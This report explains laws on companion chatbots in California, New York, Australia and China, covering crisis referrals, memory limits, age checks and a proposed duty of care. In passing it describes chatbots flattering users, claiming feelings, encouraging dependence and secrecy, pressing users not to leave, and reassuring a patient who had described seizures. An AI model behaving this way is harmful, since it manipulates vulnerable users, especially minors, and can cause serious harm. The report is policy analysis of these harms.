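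Courts could take both warnings seriously by defining defects narrowly. If a court held OpenAI liable just because ChatGPT discussed epilepsy medicine, the company's easiest response would be to block the subject. If the court instead defined the defect as continuing to reassure a patient who had described seizures, blocking the subject would be a poor remedy, and OpenAI would have a reason to make the model recognize the symptoms and change its advice.

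## Do new laws require better filters or different products?

Unlike courts, which judge a chatbot after someone gets hurt, legislators can tell companies in advance what to build. The first American laws on companion chatbots, which New York and California adopted in 2025, mostly require crisis messages and reminders that the user is talking to software. Their 2026 laws also restrict the chatbot's design by limiting memory and simulated affection. But these stronger duties protect only minors, and a company could try to meet some of them with a filter.

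### Three kinds of duty

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) sorts such rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" limit who can use a chatbot and what it can produce. Australia, for example, requires age checks on chatbots with a high risk of producing sexual or self-harm material. Relational measures, such as China's ban on virtual partners for minors, address the relationship between the user and the chatbot. Accountability measures, such as California's coming requirement for independent audits, help outsiders find out what a company is doing and hold it responsible for the results.

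This classification doesn't separate guardrails from repairs. Fraser and colleagues count a notice that the chatbot isn't human as a relational measure, but this scripted message leaves the chatbot's persona and memory unchanged. Blocking access, however, can remove a cause for the people it keeps out, as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat did for the teenagers it reached.

The table applies the three groups to the laws in four places.

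| Law | Access and content | Relationship with the chatbot | Accountability | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Prevent self-harm content, refer users to crisis services | Notices that the chatbot is AI, break reminders for minors | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | Injured users, through lawsuits |
| California, SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Age checks, or child protections for everyone | For minors, memory off by default, two hours a day, no romance | Risk assessments, independent audits | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents |
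| New York, Article 47 (2025) | Detect suicidal users, refer them to crisis services | Notices at the start and every three hours | No regular reports | Attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Age checks; for minors, no sexual or pro-suicide content | For minors, no claimed feelings, flattery or use of old personal details | Public complaints website | Attorney general |
| Australia, online safety code | Age checks or safeguards on outputs, depending on risk | Few explicit duties | Risk assessments, complaints system, yearly reports | eSafety Commissioner |
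| China, interim measures (July 2026) | No self-harm, obscene or politically forbidden content | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, easy exit for everyone | Security assessments | Cyberspace regulators and other authorities |

### Crisis messages and reminders

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. New York's Article 47 exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025). Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but New York's may not. That would be a serious gap, since ChatGPT is the product in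 the Raine and Soelberg cases.

Both laws require guardrails for users who express suicidal thoughts, in the form of a protocol that includes referral to a crisis service. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such users.

California will also make companies report how many crisis referrals they issued each year. This number will be hard to interpret, because a rising total could mean better detection, more people in distress, or a few people seeing the same message repeatedly. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine's chats alone would have added more than 100 to the total. The number of people who contacted a helpline after seeing a referral would be more useful, but collecting it would be more intrusive.

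The reminder requirements are also easy to meet. SB 243 requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a notice for every user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours. Someone could talk to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night and never see the three-hour reminder.

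Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties that help fund suicide prevention, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Fraser and colleagues write that victims can also sue under New York's law, but WSHU mentions only the attorney general.

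### California turns off the memory

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

The law replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with much broader ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). The old duties appear to end in January. If so, minors will lose the three-hour reminders and the specific rule against sexual images six months before most of the replacements take effect.

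For users under 18, the new default settings turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. They also limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A filter can't satisfy these rules, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot writes. They restrict memory and very long conversations, which both seem to contribute to harm.

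The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) makes an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds, letting a company leave memory on by default if it has effective controls against "the risk of degradation" of its safety measures. Those controls can include limits on conversations with many turns. The risk closely matches the weakness OpenAI admitted in August 2025.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or giving excessive praise. These rules cover outputs, so a company could keep a possessive persona and try to block its worst lines. But excessive praise is as hard to filter as other sycophancy, so rewriting the persona or retraining the model may be the easier way to comply. Auditors could encourage these changes by testing long conversations instead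 of just checking that a filter exists, but the first audits of chatbots already on the market aren't due until 2029.

The crisis rules are weaker than some headlines suggested. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reported that companies must have protocols to notify parents when young users show signs of distress. But when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide, the law lets a company either alert a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company must try to notify a parent if it knows that the child has already died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

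Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over violations of some of the duties, including the limits on memory and romance. California was blunter with toys. A separate law imposes a four-year ban on making and selling those that contain companion chatbots, according to The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*.

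### New York bans a dozen features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 on 28 October 2026. It covers almost any conversational generative AI system, including chatbots not marketed as companions (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026). This closes the possible ChatGPT gap, but only for minors.

The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Among other things, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, present opinions as its own, flatter them, or encourage them to keep their conversations secret. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law describes its targets as design features but defines most of them by the chatbot's outputs, so filtering remains one way to comply.

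One prohibition would change the product more directly but could make some teenagers less safe. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make it harder for a companion chatbot to build intimacy with a 14-year-old. But the rule has no safety exception, so as written it could also forbid OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to the next. A further ban on unprompted questions about a user's emotions could make a chatbot less likely to ask a distressed teenager how they are.

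California avoids the memory problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules, and this conflict would be a good place to start.

### Australia and China

Australia's code, as Fraser and colleagues describe it, applies to services that can generate or provide access to harmful content, including pornography sites and file storage as well as chatbots. Providers of high-risk chatbots must check users' ages, while providers of medium-risk ones can instead reduce harmful outputs. Industry drafted the code. The eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, approved it and can seek penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars.

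The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must enforce terms that require their customers to obey the code. This gives the regulator some influence over open models, though not over copies that people have already downloaded.

Fraser and colleagues consider this the most balanced of the approaches they studied because it combines industry's expertise with real enforcement. (Ciriello, one of the researchers, discloses an honorary advisory role with the commissioner.) But they find that it imposes few explicit duties concerning relationships. A chatbot that never produced restricted material could still make a 15-year-old dependent on it without clearly breaking the code. Australia therefore holds companies strongly accountable, but mostly for access and outputs, although future guidance could make them assess dependence too.

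China's measures cover services that simulate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction, and they protect adults as well as minors. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) shows how many possible causes they address:

- Companies may not make replacing social interaction or inducing dependence a goal of the service, which concerns their incentives.
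- They may not cater excessively to users, which is close to a ban on sycophancy.
- They must clean and label their training data and use methods such as adversarial training to make outputs safer.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the person there by continuing the conversation.

The exit rule would cover many of the messages that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps send to keep users from leaving. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. A company must submit a security assessment when it launches such a service, and again if it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

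On paper, China's rules go furthest in addressing underlying causes. They also forbid content that harms the nation's "honor" or contradicts "core socialist values", so the system that protects users from manipulation also enforces political censorship. Because the measures don't define "excessively catering", officials have a lot of discretion over what it means.

China also requires more intervention in a crisis. If a user of any age clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the company must promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. In ChatGPT, an adult chooses whether to nominate a trusted contact. China's rule will reach people who would never have nominated one, but others may hide suicidal thoughts if they know the chatbot will alert their family. An earlier draft of the rule required a human to take over the conversation in extreme cases, but the final version dropped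 this.

### Do labels, reminders and age checks work?

There is little evidence that the most common duties work. Fraser and colleagues note that people can respond emotionally to a chatbot while knowing that it isn't human, and may deliberately treat it as a person because they enjoy the conversation more. They still support telling users that a chatbot isn't human, because such notices are cheap and may help some users. Their argument relies on research into how people respond to chatbots, not on a trial of the notices. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling advice as coming from an AI didn't make it less influential, which is another reason to doubt that notices work.

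Break reminders are as easy to dismiss as other scripted messages. A time limit should do more because it ends the conversation. But California's two-hour limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it could open another company's app.

Age checks involve a tradeoff even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a service has one million users, 100,000 of them minors, and predicts age from how people write. If it identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. A third of the flagged users would be adults who have to prove their age, while 10,000 minors would keep the adult version. These rates are invented, but any company using age prediction has to balance missing minors against wrongly flagging adults. OpenAI plans to let adults correct mistakes by verifying their age, according to Fraser and colleagues.

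Age checks can expose identity documents or other sensitive data. New York reduces this risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately in most cases, and to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the protections meant for children, though an adult who wants the chatbot to remember past conversations must still convince the company that they aren't a child. These rules sensibly limit the privacy risk, but they aren't evidence that age checks keep minors out.

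### Vague terms and lost services

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says several terms in New York's law are broad or undefined. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A homework helper may be presenting a personal opinion when it writes "I think your opening paragraph is weak", or claiming a professional relationship when it calls itself a tutor, though neither seems harmful.

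Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, warns that companies could restrict minors' access to tutoring, coding and career tools. *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (Stieber, 2026) also reports the group's view that New York's law may violate the First Amendment. Tech:NYC has an interest in weaker rules, but its worry about lost services is reasonable. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a company might find it cheaper to exclude minors than to work out what counts as flattery. New York exempts tools for research or technical assistance, but only if they can't discuss anything else. China's rules are clearer because they explicitly exempt educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

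Newsom had similar concerns in 2025, when he vetoed AB 1064. That bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. In his veto message, quoted by the California Legislature, he argued that young people can't prepare for a world full of AI if the state stops them from using it. SB 1119 addresses part of this objection by changing how chatbots work for children without requiring companies to exclude them.

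The free-speech objection is strongest against New York's bans on opinions and flattery, because people can lawfully express both. As the Garcia case showed, American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Rules on memory and push notifications are probably easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot writes.

### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think that even the best existing rules combined would be too narrow. In their view, the basic problem is that companies profit from people's emotional reliance, while users and their families are harmed when it goes wrong. They argue that many areas of law already impose heavier obligations on powerful parties who benefit from others' reliance. They therefore propose that companion chatbot providers have a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users'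 best interests. Specific rules would remain, but following them wouldn't be enough to prove that a company had met the duty.

That last condition matters most for the choice between filters and redesign, because it would stop companies from using an inexpensive warning as a complete defence. Fraser and colleagues cite Britain, which planned a broad duty for online platforms but, under pressure for clarity, ended up with fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them.

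Companies would object, with some justification, that they can't comply with a duty nobody has defined. Fraser and colleagues reply that courts already apply open-ended standards such as reasonableness, and that regulators and industry could develop guidance together. They leave a full account of the duty to later work.

The proposal would add the most for adults, because neither SB 1119 nor Article 48 would require a different chatbot for someone like Bowen Wan, who was 31. A statute could also cover people who suffered delusions but no physical injury, whose claims courts might otherwise reject.

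A duty to take reasonable steps would be easier to enforce than a duty to act in users' best interests. A court could ask whether OpenAI tested a model for sycophancy before releasing it and acted on the results. The court would find it much harder to decide whether a widower who enjoys talking to a companion chatbot every evening would be better off without it.
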